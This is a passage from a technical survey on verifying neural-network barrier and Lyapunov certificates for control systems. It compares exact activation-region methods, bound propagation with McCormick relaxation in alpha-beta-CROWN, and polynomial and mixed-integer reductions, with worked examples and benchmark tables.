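The two systems with the most state variables have linear dynamics. The spacecraft model uses linearised equations of relative motion, and its inputs enter through a constant matrix. The nonlinear systems have only two or three state variables, and even these become simple once the gradient is constant. For the aircraft, w_S · f(x) is w1·sin ψ + w2·cos ψ, which depends only on the heading ψ. These experiments test the method on large networks, but provide little evidence about its performance on difficult dynamics.

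### Is the verification exact?

A numerical check of this exact condition may still be wrong, because the nonlinear programs can have several local minima and a standard solver may stop at one that is not the global minimum. If the solver returns a nonnegative local minimum when the global minimum is negative, the verifier accepts an unsafe barrier. Ren and colleagues make this criticism and point out that the 2023 guarantee holds only if the solver finds the global minimum every time.

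The programs for points where regions meet have another weakness. Setting all multipliers to zero always gives the value zero, which counts as safe, so a local solver that starts near a harmless state can stop there even if a violation exists elsewhere.

How serious this is depends on the system. On Darboux, the boundary inside a region is a line segment, and w_S · f(x) along it is a quadratic in one variable, so a formula gives the minimum. When the region check is a linear program, local minima are not a problem, but rounding still is. Rounding can also affect the listing step, which solves linear programs in floating-point arithmetic. If the result wrongly shows that a region misses the boundary, the method skips that region.

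The test that C contains no unsafe states also has a gap. It examines only states where b(x) = 0, so it would miss an obstacle that lies entirely where b is positive. A network that is positive everywhere has no boundary, so it would pass every check while classifying every state as safe. The two later methods close this gap by assuming that the unsafe set is connected and finding one unsafe state where b is negative. If the boundary does not touch the unsafe set, b must then be negative on the whole unsafe set.

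### SEEV: fewer regions and a walk along the boundary

In *SEEV*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) train the network so that its boundary crosses fewer regions, which reduces the computation needed to list them. They also find those regions without a grid.

The training loss includes a term that encourages nearby boundary states to share the same pattern of active neurons. A neuron's on/off state has no useful gradient, so the term replaces it with the smooth value 1/(1 + e^(−kp)), where p is the pre-activation and k is usually 4. It clusters the samples where |b(x)| is small and penalises differences between the patterns within each cluster. Penalising differences across the whole boundary would push the network towards a single pattern everywhere, making the boundary flat.

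For the spacecraft network with four layers of 8 neurons, the term's strongest setting cut the number of boundary regions from more than 6,000 to 627, and the barrier still covered as much of the safe region. With two layers of 16 neurons, the team could not obtain a verified network without the term because there were too many regions. A weak setting gave 204,175 regions and the strongest gave 13,930. The term can also make the safe set smaller. On one aircraft network, it reduced the number of regions from 40 to 13 but lost about 6% of the coverage.

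To find the regions, SEEV starts with an unsafe state where b is negative and an initial state where b is positive. The boundary must cross the line between them, and repeated halving finds a region where it does. From there, SEEV walks along the boundary:

1. For each neuron, a linear program asks whether the part of the boundary in the current region reaches that neuron's kink.
2. If it does, switching the neuron on or off gives a neighbouring region.
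3. Another linear program confirms that the boundary crosses this neighbour, and the search continues from there until it finds no new regions.

This works without interval bounds, so loose bounds in deep networks no longer create useless candidates. The walk finds only the part of the boundary connected to its starting point, which is enough if that part separates the initial set from the unsafe set.

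Where regions meet, SEEV first checks whether b rises in all of them with zero input. If inputs are unlimited, it then checks whether some component of L_g b has the same sign in all of them, as in the example with four regions. It solves the full nonlinear program only if these checks fail.

| System | State variables | Network | Boundary regions | SEEV | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 2 layers of 512 | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s |
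| Aircraft | 3 | 1 layer of 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 207 s |
| Linear test system | 8 | 4 layers of 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | over 3 h |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 2 layers of 8 | 2,200 | 9.8 s | 179 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 4 layers of 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 299 s |

The Darboux row probably overstates the gain from the new search. In the 2023 experiments, a network of the same size had 1,150 boundary regions instead of 15 and took 620 seconds, close to the 631 seconds reported here for the older method. If that time comes from a similar network, much of the speedup comes from the simpler boundary. The aircraft row is better evidence, because the number of regions is close to the 5,695 in the 2023 experiments and SEEV was about ten times faster. On the eight-dimensional system, the older method spends its time on the grid.

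The easy checks were enough at almost all kinks. Checking the kinks took measurable time only for the spacecraft, where it accounted for 14.3 of the 60.1 seconds with the larger network.

When verification fails, SEEV adds the violating state to the training data as a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Darboux and the eight-dimensional system, with four network shapes each and three random seeds per shape. With counterexamples, 12 of the 24 runs produced a verified barrier within 50 rounds of training, compared with one of 24 without them.

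SEEV's formal guarantee requires solving the nonlinear programs with dReal. An "unsat" answer from dReal covers the whole region, which removes the risk of a wrong local minimum. But dReal can give false alarms, so a failed check does not always mean the barrier is wrong. dReal had failed on entire networks of 64 neurons, but here it checks one region at a time, with every neuron already fixed as on or off. The formula still contains a linear inequality for each neuron, but dReal no longer has to search through combinations of neuron states.

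### A condition that can also refute

Ren and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, consider only systems without a free input. This lets them use a smaller set of directions, the Clarke tangent cone. A direction belongs to it only if it points into C from every nearby state of C as well as from x itself. (Zhang and colleagues also use the name "Clarke" in 2023, but their definition is that of the larger cone, usually called the Bouligand cone.)

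The two conditions differ at the tip of a wedge-shaped obstacle. Let b(x) = |x1| − x2, so the unsafe states form a wedge above the origin with its tip pointing down. A vehicle drifts upwards at speed 0.5 and can steer sideways, with dx1/dt = u and |u| ≤ 1. It must steer right with u ≥ 0.5 when it is to the right of the tip, and left with u ≤ −0.5 when it is to the left. At the tip either direction is safe, and the condition from 2023 accepts the state because the velocity has to satisfy the constraint from only one region. The Clarke cone requires the velocity to satisfy the constraints from both regions, and no input can do that.

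The vehicle can stay safe, but only with a controller that jumps from steering left to steering right. Requiring the Clarke cone would therefore reject a usable barrier when the input is free. With a fixed Lipschitz controller, the Bouligand and Clarke conditions are equivalent over the whole boundary. If the controller steers right at the tip, it also steers right just to the left of the tip, where the vehicle hits the obstacle. The Bouligand condition fails at those nearby states, and the Clarke condition fails at the tip itself.

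The benefit of the Clarke cone is that kinks need no separate check. It is enough to check w_S · f(x) ≥ 0 in the regions that the boundary passes through or runs along, which Ren and colleagues call valid. Regions that touch the boundary only at a corner do not count, and including them can cause false alarms. For example, the function

b(x) = 1 − |x1| − |x2| + 0.5·ReLU(x2 − 1)

has the same safe set as the diamond. At the top corner, the velocity (0.9, −1) points into the diamond. But the region with x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 1 also touches this corner, and its gradient is (−1, −0.5), which gives a rate of −0.4. The validity test discards this region because it shares only a single point with the boundary.

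The 2023 condition avoids this problem in theory by checking only the interior of each region. Ren and colleagues point out that optimisation software does not accept the strict inequalities that define an interior. Replacing them with non-strict ones includes the corner in the check again, so a failed check no longer proves that the barrier is invalid.

| | 2023 method | SEEV | Ren and colleagues |
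|---|---|---|---|
| Free control input | Yes | Yes | No |
| What must hold at a kink | One region accepts some input | One region accepts some input | b does not fall in any valid region |
| Separate checks where regions meet | Yes | Yes, easy ones first | No |
| Status of the condition | Necessary and sufficient | Stated as sufficient | Necessary and sufficient |

Ren and colleagues assume that b is zero only on the boundary. A ReLU network can violate this assumption by being zero on a whole region. Their theorem covers any piecewise linear network, including those with leaky ReLU neurons, which have a small positive slope where ReLU's slope is zero.

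The search for regions resembles SEEV's. It starts from two states where b has opposite signs, repeatedly halves the line between them until the ends are very close, and then moves from region to region across shared faces. This avoids checking every combination of regions that meet at a point. If n regions meet, there are up to 2^n − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten regions, but at most ten valid regions.

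For nonlinear systems, the method then runs an optimiser to search for a boundary state where w_S · f(x) is negative. Any such state refutes the barrier, even if it does not minimise this expression. If the optimiser finds none, the method uses dReal to try to prove that none exists. The result is inconclusive only if dReal returns "delta-sat". For polynomial systems, Z3 could settle these cases too, although the experiments used dReal. For linear systems, the method decides each region with a linear program.

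Ren and colleagues tested 24 barriers on four systems. They proved 17 valid and refuted the other seven. On the same barriers, the 2023 method proved five valid, returned "unknown" for 13 and ran out of memory on six. The table shows some of the results.

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Ren and colleagues | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 32 | proved, 3.9 s | proved, 24 s |
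| Arch3 | 2 | 2 layers of 96 | refuted, 774 s | unknown, 1,645 s |
| Complex | 3 | 2 layers of 96 | proved, 19,686 s | out of memory |
| Linear4d | 4 | 16 | proved, 9.6 s | unknown, 286 s |
| Linear4d | 4 | 2 layers of 24 | refuted, 22,571 s | out of memory |
| Decay | 6 | 2 layers of 8 | proved, 348 s | unknown, 4,381 s |
| Decay | 6 | 2 layers of 12 | refuted, 31,113 s | out of memory |

The new method was faster in every case that both completed except one, an Arch3 network with 128 neurons, where both took about 200 seconds. Decay is the only system in the three sets of experiments that is nonlinear and has more than three state variables.

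The comparison leaves out SEEV, which had already replaced the grid with a walk along the boundary, so we can't tell how much of the speedup comes from the new condition rather than the walk. SEEV verified a spacecraft barrier with 32 neurons and six state variables in a minute, whereas Ren and colleagues needed more than eight hours for a Decay barrier with 24 neurons. The two times are not directly comparable, because the spacecraft has linear dynamics and its network was trained to have few boundary regions.

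All three methods visit every region that the boundary crosses, even where the barrier's margin is wide enough for one rough bound to verify many regions at once. They also depend on the network being piecewise linear. Zhang and colleagues describe exact verification of other networks, such as those with tanh neurons, as an open problem.

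## Bounding the gradient and the dynamics together

A verifier can avoid enumerating activation regions by cutting the state space into larger pieces and computing a lower bound on the whole Lie derivative over each piece. This also works for smooth activations such as tanh. CROWN already bounds a network's value this way, but bounding the Lie derivative requires an extra rule for products of two quantities that both vary with the state.

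### McCormick relaxation

Suppose that a lies between a_L and a_U, and d lies between d_L and d_U. Then a − a_L and d − d_L are both nonnegative, and so is their product. Multiplying out gives

a·d ≥ a_L·d + d_L·a − a_L·d_L.

Starting from a_U − a and d_U − d gives a second lower bound,

a·d ≥ a_U·d + d_U·a − a_U·d_U,

and the two mixed pairs give upper bounds. McCormick published these inequalities in 1976. The right-hand sides contain a and d only separately, so a verifier can replace each of them with its own linear bound in the state. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also valid.

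The error of the first bound is (a − a_L)(d − d_L), which is at most the product of the two widths. If both widths shrink in proportion to the piece, halving the piece cuts this error to a quarter.

### The diamond again

Under the dynamics dx/dt = −x, every trajectory heads straight for the origin. For the diamond-shaped barrier function b(x) = 1 − |x1| − |x2|, the Lie derivative on the rectangle [−0.5, 0.5] × [0.5, 1] is |x1| + x2 wherever the gradient exists, and its smallest value is 0.5.

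Interval arithmetic gives a weaker result. The kink at x1 = 0 crosses the rectangle, so the first gradient entry ranges over [−1, 1]. The velocity −x1 ranges over [−0.5, 0.5], so their product could be as low as −0.5. The second product is (−1)·(−x2) = x2, which is at least 0.5, so the sum is at least 0.

Averaging the two McCormick bounds makes a and d cancel and leaves −0.5 for the first product. The Lie derivative is therefore at least x2 − 0.5, and the minimum of that is again 0. The benefit appears only when the verifier adds another term. With α(r) = r, the class-K condition requires L_f b(x) + b(x) ≥ 0. (The true value of this sum is 1 everywhere.) CROWN's bound on the same rectangle is b(x) ≥ 0.5 − x2, so

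L_f b(x) + b(x) ≥ (x2 − 0.5) + (0.5 − x2) = 0,

which proves the condition. Intervals give 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and prove nothing, because they combine the lowest Lie derivative, at x2 = 0.5, with the lowest b, which occurs at larger x2.

Splitting at x1 = 0 makes the gradient constant on each half. On the right half, the Lie derivative is x1 + x2, and even interval bounds now give its true minimum of 0.5. The linear bounds are exact there and give L_f b(x) + b(x) = 1, while interval bounds give 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

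### Linear bounds on the gradient

Vertovec and colleagues use McCormick relaxation twice, first inside the network's gradient and then on the product of the gradient and the dynamics. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of matrices. Hidden layer i contributes its Jacobian, J_i = diag(σ′(p_i))·W_i, and the output layer contributes its weights. On each piece of the state space, the method does the following:

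1. It runs ordinary bound propagation to find linear bounds on b and the range of every pre-activation.
2. It encloses each neuron's slope σ′(p) between two lines. For tanh, the slope is the bell-shaped function 1 − tanh²(p), and both lines run parallel to the chord between the two ends of the neuron's range.
3. It multiplies these lines by the weights to get linear bounds on each entry of J_i. A negative weight swaps the upper and lower lines.
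4. Starting from the output, it rewrites the bounds on the later layers in terms of the previous layer's pre-activations, using linear bounds on the activation in between.
5. Both factors now depend on the same variables. The method applies McCormick relaxation to each product of entries, adds up the results, and moves back one layer. It repeats this until only the state remains.

A network with one neuron in each of two layers, b(x) = tanh(tanh(x)), shows the effect. For x in [0, 0.5], the gradient is the product of two slopes:

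- d = σ′(x) falls from 1 to 0.786, and d ≥ 1 − 0.427·x.
- a = σ′(tanh(x)) falls from 1 to 0.814. The chord gives a ≥ 1 − 0.403·tanh(x), and since tanh(x) ≤ x, a ≥ 1 − 0.403·x.

The first McCormick inequality then gives a·d ≥ 0.960 − 0.665·x. Intervals give the constant bound 0.640, which is exact at x = 0.5 but far too low at x = 0, where the true gradient is 1. The linear bound is slightly worse at x = 0.5, where it gives 0.628, but it rises with the gradient as x falls.

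### The dynamics and the best input

The dynamics need linear bounds too. The method expands f around the centre c of the piece:

f(x) = f(c) + ∇f(c)(x − c) + R(x).

The first two terms are linear in x, and the second derivatives of f limit the size of the remainder R. For the first Darboux equation, dx1/dt = x2 + 2·x1·x2, the remainder is 2(x1 − c1)(x2 − c2). It is at most 0.02 on a square of half-width 0.1 and at most 0.005 on one of half-width 0.05. The same expansion applies to g. If the user cannot supply a formula for the dynamics, the method can use a Lipschitz constant. If the dynamics are themselves a network, bound propagation gives the linear bounds directly.

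A second round of McCormick relaxation then bounds the products of the gradient with f and g, giving a linear lower bound on L_f b and linear bounds on L_g b.

Verifying a control barrier function also requires a lower bound on the contribution of the best input. Suppose there is one input with |u| ≤ m, and write v(x) for L_g b(x). The best input contributes m·|v(x)|, but the verifier has only the bounds v_L(x) ≤ v(x) ≤ v_U(x). The input u = m contributes at least m·v_L(x), and u = −m contributes at least −m·v_U(x), so the verifier can use whichever bound is higher on the piece. However, m·|v_L(x)| is not a valid lower bound, because v could be zero where v_L is −1. With several inputs, the verifier uses the higher bound for each and adds them.

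The sum of the three parts (L_f b, the input's contribution and α(b)) has a linear lower bound over the piece. A piece within the designated safe set passes if that bound is nonnegative throughout, or if the upper bound on b is negative. For a piece in the unsafe set, the upper bound on b must be negative.

The method can also refute a barrier by using the opposite bounds. If the lower bound on b is nonnegative at some state and the upper bound on the condition is negative there, that state is a real violation. Unlike a "delta-sat" result from dReal, it cannot be a false alarm, so a learner can safely add it to the training data.

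### Splitting simplices

If neither test succeeds, the bounds are too loose and the verifier splits the piece. Vertovec and colleagues use simplices instead of boxes. A simplex is a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three, and a shape with n + 1 corners in n dimensions. A linear function on a simplex takes its minimum at a corner, so the verifier only needs to evaluate its bounds at the corners.

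The method uses simplices because the barrier condition couples several state variables, which makes a cut along a single axis less effective. Each split cuts a simplex at the midpoint of its longest edge, which may run diagonally. In the diamond example, a diagonal divides the rectangle into two triangles. The first split cuts both triangles at the midpoint of that diagonal, (0, 0.75). Two of the resulting four triangles still cross the kink at x1 = 0. Splitting those two again gives six triangles in total, none of which crosses the kink.

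The formula requires the class-K inequality only where b(x) ≥ 0. But if the verifier proves the inequality throughout every simplex that may contain such states, the proof also covers a thin layer just outside the boundary, so the verifier doesn't need to check the gradient separately.

### ReLU barriers

Hu and colleagues developed a related method for ReLU barriers in 2024. They point out that earlier methods based on linear bounds lost the linear form when multiplying the gradient by nonlinear dynamics, and used interval arithmetic instead. Their own method, which is incomplete, keeps the bounds linear in the state throughout. They write the slope of a ReLU as a Heaviside step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 where its input is zero, and combine its bounds with linear bounds on the dynamics.

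For p between l < 0 and u > 0, the step function lies between the constants 0 and 1, and also between the lines p/u and 1 − p/l. Both pairs of bounds are 1 apart at p = 0, so linear bounds do not remove the difficulty with kinks.

This looseness can be useful when the input is free. If a verifier allows every slope from 0 to 1 at a kink and chooses one input for the whole piece, a proof shows that this input works on both sides of the kink. In the earlier system, where the input acts only on x1, L_g b ranges over [−1, 1] at the top corner of the diamond. No single input is guaranteed to raise b there, so such a verifier never accepts the barrier.

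In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues put bound propagation and branch and bound inside the training loop, so that verification guides the training of the barrier.

### Measured results

Vertovec and colleagues tested six tanh barriers and verified all of them on the entire state space. They set α(r) = r and always averaged the two McCormick bounds with equal weights.

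| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Simplices | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics with exponential and sine terms, one disc-shaped obstacle | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| Cubic dynamics, a disc and an L-shaped obstacle | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| Aircraft and obstacle, fixed controller | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
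| Two-input test system, free inputs | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | not applicable |
| Cart-pole, free input | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

The count includes simplices that the verifier later split. On the first two systems, the new method was 383 and 312 times faster than dReal on identical networks. Part of the speedup comes from processing many simplices at once on a graphics card, although the card was a modest consumer model with 6 GB of memory.

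Network size mainly affects the time per simplex. The Darboux network has four times as many hidden neurons as the aircraft network, and each simplex took about 16 times as long. The number of simplices depends on how complicated the condition is and how many state variables there are. In the Darboux run, the smallest triangles lie where b or the barrier condition is close to zero, and the mesh stays coarse elsewhere.

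Vertovec and colleagues consider a direct comparison with methods for ReLU barriers meaningless because the networks differ. Their aircraft example has the same dynamics and fixed controller as the earlier one in which dReal rejected a ReLU barrier. Training here produced a valid barrier for that controller, so the earlier rejection does not mean the controller is unsafe everywhere.

The cart-pole result has a limitation that the percentage does not show. The safe set restricts the cart to within 2 metres of the centre, while the state space also limits both velocities and keeps the pole's angle within 30 degrees. The verified formula does not require b to be negative at the limits of the state space. If b is nonnegative there, the pole could fall past 30 degrees, and the proof would no longer apply.

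### From networks to computation graphs

These methods were written specifically for barriers, while α,β-CROWN gradually became general enough to handle the same problem. Shi and colleagues credit Xu and co-authors with extending bound propagation to general computation graphs in 2020. A computation graph represents a function as a network of elementary steps, such as additions, multiplications and sines. CROWN's backward pass needs only linear bounds for each type of step, and McCormick relaxation provides them for multiplication.

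Branch and bound took longer to catch up. A ReLU has an obvious splitting point at zero, after which it is linear on both sides, but a sine or a product has none. GenBaB, the method that Shi and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN, has to choose both the point and the neuron:

- For the point, it tries many candidates in advance and measures the area between the upper and lower lines on each side of the split. It stores the best point for each range in a table, which takes between 49 and 761 seconds per model.
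- For the neuron, it estimates how much each split would improve the final bound. It saves time by using stored linear bounds that lead directly from the neuron to the input.

The choice of neuron matters more than the choice of splitting point. On the sine network mentioned earlier, an older selection rule that always splits at the midpoint verified 9 of 100 queries. The new rule raised this to 56, and optimising the splitting points added four more.

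The test most similar to a barrier condition comes from power grids. A neural network outputs an operating plan, and the verifier must show that the plan satisfies constraints containing sines, squares and products. GenBaB verified 22 of the 23 queries, and the remaining one had a counterexample. Bound propagation without splitting verified only 16.

GenBaB splits neurons and other intermediate quantities, which is necessary for image networks with thousands of inputs. A barrier has only a few inputs, so a verifier can split the state space directly. These splits tighten every relaxation at once, including those for the dynamics.

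### Lyapunov functions and learned controllers

The first large test on control problems concerned Lyapunov functions. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural controller together with a Lyapunov function V and verifies the pair with α,β-CROWN. The systems run in discrete time, so the Lyapunov condition compares V at the current and next states and doesn't involve a gradient. The condition still combines several networks with nonlinear dynamics in a single formula.

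The set they want to certify, V(x) < ρ within a box, depends on the network, while the verifier accepts only boxes as input. Earlier work required V to decrease everywhere in the box and then looked for the largest set V(x) < ρ that fits inside. Yang and colleagues instead ask the verifier to prove, for every x in the box, that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or V decreases and the next state is still in the box.

States outside the set satisfy the first part of the condition and need no further proof. This also lets the certified set extend to the edges of the box. In their example, the next state is 0.9·x, V(x) is the squared distance from the origin and the box is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The earlier approach certifies only the largest disc inside the square, which covers 79% of the square's area. The new condition certifies the whole square.

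Training finds counterexamples with a gradient-based search that takes little compute, and the verifier runs only after training. A penalty on the weights keeps the networks from becoming too steep, which makes the bounds tighter. Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for a planar quadrotor with six state variables. In a harder version, the quadrotor has only six distance measurements from a lidar sensor, and a third network estimates its state. The verifier must then also track the estimation errors, which brings the total to eight variables, and verification took 8.9 hours.

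On networks from earlier work, α,β-CROWN was faster than a mixed-integer solver for the larger systems, taking 129 seconds instead of 448 for a cart-pole. The mixed-integer solver was slightly faster for the pendulum because startup took up most of α,β-CROWN's 11 seconds.

### The barrier condition in α,β-CROWN

The final step was to include gradients. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to apply the tool to reachability, stability and barrier functions. The user writes the barrier, the controller and the dynamics in PyTorch and marks where the gradient is needed. The tool then adds steps to the computation graph to calculate the gradient by the chain rule. This makes the gradient an ordinary part of the graph, so its product with the dynamics is an ordinary multiplication.

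For a control barrier function, the tutorial uses the same device as Yang and colleagues. Let D be a box that contains the whole set where b(x) ≥ 0. The verifier has to prove for every x in D that

b(x) < 0, or max over u of [L_f b(x) + L_g b(x) u] + α·b(x) ≥ 0,

where u runs over the corners of the set of admissible inputs and α is a positive constant. For limits of the form |u_j| ≤ m_j, the user can replace the corners with the explicit formula for the best input, because the tool supports absolute values.

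Requiring D to contain the whole set avoids the cart-pole problem, because a trajectory cannot leave D without first crossing the boundary of the barrier. For Lyapunov functions, the certified set may touch the edge of the box, so Li and colleagues add the condition that the velocity there does not point outwards. The same condition would work for a barrier.

The tool first searches for violations by gradient descent, then tries a single pass of bound propagation, and finally splits the box. It offers two simple splitting rules: cut the longest side, or cut the side with the largest product of width and coefficient in the linear lower bound. Li and colleagues often prefer the second rule but note that it does not always help. It fails on the diamond. The averaged bound on the rectangle was x2 − 0.5, where x1 has coefficient zero, so the rule cuts x2 and the bound for the lower half is still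 0. Cutting the longest side splits x1 at zero and immediately gives the true minimum, 0.5.

If the time limit expires first, the tool returns "unknown". Li and colleagues call the splitting stage a complete verifier, but for a smooth barrier it can be complete only for properties that hold with a margin.

### When the margin is zero

The Darboux polynomial b(x) = 12·x2² − 8·x1² + 10·x1 − 5 shows why a margin is necessary. Its Lie derivative is −2·x2·b(x). With α(r) = 4r, the quantity that must be nonnegative is

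L_f b(x) + 4·b(x) = (4 − 2·x2)·b(x).

This is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative just outside. Where the boundary crosses a piece, b is zero, so the verifier cannot use the exemption for b(x) < 0 and must find a lower bound that is at least zero. The bound cannot exceed the true value, which is also zero, so it must be exactly zero along the whole curved boundary within the piece. A linear function that is zero along a curve is zero everywhere, but zero is not a valid lower bound just outside the boundary, where the quantity is negative. No linear bound can therefore succeed on this piece, or on any smaller piece that the boundary crosses.

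Looking for a counterexample does not help, because the barrier is valid. The verifier keeps splitting until it runs out of time. Changing α does not help either, since α(0) = 0.

As with dReal, the usual solution is to train for a margin. Vertovec and colleagues use a loss function that keeps decreasing as the value of the condition increases, even after that value becomes positive.

For Lyapunov functions a zero margin at the equilibrium is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts through the equilibrium, where the bounds have to be tightest. For continuous time, Li and colleagues leave out a small set V(x) < c1 around it, much as Fossil 2.0 does with dReal. The proof then shows that trajectories reach that small set and stay there, but not that they converge to the equilibrium. A numerical tolerance has a similar effect. In one of their discrete-time examples,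 the verifier proves only that

V(next state) < 0.9·V(x) + 10^(−6).

This guarantees that V falls until it is close to 10^(−5), but says nothing about whether it falls further.

### The cost of more state variables

A barrier with a small positive margin can be almost as difficult to verify as one with no margin. If the barrier is smooth, the error of the linear bounds is roughly proportional to the square of a piece's width, so a margin 100 times smaller requires pieces about 10 times narrower near the boundary. The number of pieces along the boundary then grows by a factor of 10 with two state variables, 1,000 with four and 100,000 with six. With interval bounds, whose error is proportional to the width, the factors would be 100, a million and 10 billion. Linear bounds therefore require far fewer pieces, but the factor still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

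Using simplices does not avoid this growth either. The standard way of dividing an n-dimensional box produces n! simplices, which is 2 in two dimensions, 24 in four and 720 in six. Halving every edge of a simplex then takes at least n rounds of splitting, which produce about 2^n pieces.

The experiments show the same pattern. For barriers with two layers of 64 neurons, Vertovec and colleagues needed 1,432 and 3,554 simplices with two state variables, 25,446 with three, and about 3 million with four, which is 119 times as many as with three. If two more variables each multiplied the count by 119, the total would be 43 billion simplices, which would take nearly a year on the same computer. This extrapolation is crude because the four-variable system, a cart-pole, also has more complicated dynamics than the three-variable aircraft.

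The quadrotor results show that systems with six or even eight variables can be verified within hours, at least in discrete time and with networks trained to be easy to verify. Yang and colleagues still list the number of dimensions as the main limitation of their method.

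## Reducing the joint problem to one that existing verifiers accept

The methods described so far extended the verifier, for example to list activation regions or bound products. It is often easier to reformulate the problem so that an existing verifier accepts it. This either introduces an approximation error, which the proof must account for, or restricts the barriers, controllers or systems to which the method applies.

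### A polynomial in place of the controller

If the barrier and the dynamics are polynomials and only the controller k is a network, then k is the only part that polynomial methods cannot read. Sha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates of Neural Network Controlled Continuous Systems via Approximations*, replace it with a polynomial that has a bounded error, as Sherlock and ReachNN* do for reachability. In outline, the reduction works like this:

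1. Find a polynomial q and a number ε such that k(x) differs from q(x) by at most ε anywhere in the state space.
2. Write the closed loop as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)(q(x) + e), where e can be any error between −ε and ε.
3. Prove the barrier condition for every state and every such e.

With a single input, the Lie derivative is linear in e, so it is enough to check e = ε and e = −ε.

For example, the system dx/dt = x + u with the controller u = −2·tanh(x) has the barrier b(x) = 1 − x². On [−1, 1], the line −1.6·x stays within 0.125 of the controller. The Lie derivative becomes

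L_f b(x) = −2x(x − 1.6x + e) = 1.2x² − 2ex.

At the boundary, where x is 1 or −1, this is at least 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.95. With the real controller it is about 1.05, so the approximation reduces the margin by a tenth. The proof would still work with any ε up to 0.6.

A sum-of-squares program finds such proofs by algebra. It looks for a multiplier λ that makes L_f b − λb a sum of squares plus a positive constant. The term λb vanishes on the boundary, so L_f b must be positive there. In the example, e = 0.125 and λ = −0.6 give

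L_f b(x) + 0.6·b(x) = 0.6x² − 0.25x + 0.6 ≈ 0.6(x − 0.208)² + 0.574.

In general, the program writes the polynomial as m(x)ᵀ W m(x), where m(x) lists all monomials up to half the polynomial's degree, and searches for a positive semidefinite matrix W. For a polynomial of degree 6, W has 10 rows if there are two state variables, 84 if there are six and 455 if there are twelve.

If b and λ are both unknown, their product makes the constraints bilinear, and solving such problems is NP-hard. Fixing b makes the constraints linear in the remaining unknowns, which gives a linear matrix inequality that convex optimisation can solve. This is a good reason to find b by training and use the algebra only for the proof. *Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Continuous Systems* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) gives the neural barrier a special form, so that the search for the worst counterexample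 becomes a polynomial optimisation problem and the final check becomes a linear matrix inequality. *Polynomial Neural Barrier Certificate Synthesis of Hybrid Systems via Counterexample Guidance* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues) extends the approach to hybrid systems, using networks that expand into polynomials.

### Polynomials proposed by a language model

*Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) fine-tunes a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to generate a candidate polynomial from a description of a system, so the candidate need not come from a network trained for that system alone. A sum-of-squares program then checks the polynomial. Barring rounding errors in the optimiser, a bad guess wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof.

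They obtained 100,000 training examples by working backwards. They sample a random polynomial b and construct dynamics for which it is a barrier. In the sign convention used here, the dynamics are

f(x) = ∇b(x) + S(x)∇b(x),

where S(x) is a skew-symmetric matrix. The second term moves the state along the level sets of b without changing its value, so L_f b(x) = ‖∇b(x)‖², which is never negative. Rescaling and shifting the coordinates produces further examples.

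The table gives success rates and average times on 1,000 test systems. PENBMI is a solver that searches for b and the multipliers together.

| State variables | Language model | Fossil 2.0 | PENBMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6%, 0.5 s | 95.2%, 1.3 s | 54.8%, 1.3 s |
| 3 | 61.6%, 1.1 s | 73.9%, 4.1 s | 38.8%, 3.2 s |
| 4 | 50.8%, 1.7 s | 41.7%, 16.8 s | 24.8%, 38.3 s |
| 5 | 50.0%, 4.0 s | 24.3%, 35.0 s | 27.2%, 55.2 s |

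Fossil succeeds more often on systems with two or three state variables, and the language model on those with four or five. But the same generator produced the training and test systems, so every test system has a polynomial barrier and dynamics of the form above. The model was trained on 100,000 examples of this form, while Fossil had no such training. The only system tested from outside the generator was a three-dimensional one from the literature, for which the model produced a valid quadratic barrier on its first attempt.

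### Mixed-integer programs: SyntheBC and NetBC

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The tool SyntheBC, which Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing ReLU Neural Networks with Two Hidden Layers as Barrier Certificates*, describe, passes the whole barrier condition to the commercial optimiser Gurobi in this form. Each ReLU neuron with a pre-activation p between l and u gets a variable t, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

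z ≥ 0, z ≥ p, z ≤ p − l(1 − t), z ≤ u·t.

If t = 1, these force z = p, and if t = 0, they force z = 0. The variable t is therefore also the slope of the neuron, so the program contains the gradient that network verifiers lack:

∇b(x) = W_3 · diag(t_2) · W_2 · diag(t_1) · W_1.

Here t_1 and t_2 are the lists of variables for the two hidden layers. For the diamond b(x) = 1 − |x1| − |x2| with dx/dt = −x, numbering the variables by neuron gives

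L_f b = (t1 − t2)·x1 + (t3 − t4)·x2.

Minimising this subject to b(x) = 0 gives 1, so the boundary condition holds.

Zhao and colleagues restrict the barrier to two hidden layers so that the gradient contains products of at most two of these variables. They also replace nonlinear dynamics with piecewise linear functions. The product of gradient and dynamics is then quadratic, and Gurobi can minimise it over the whole state space.

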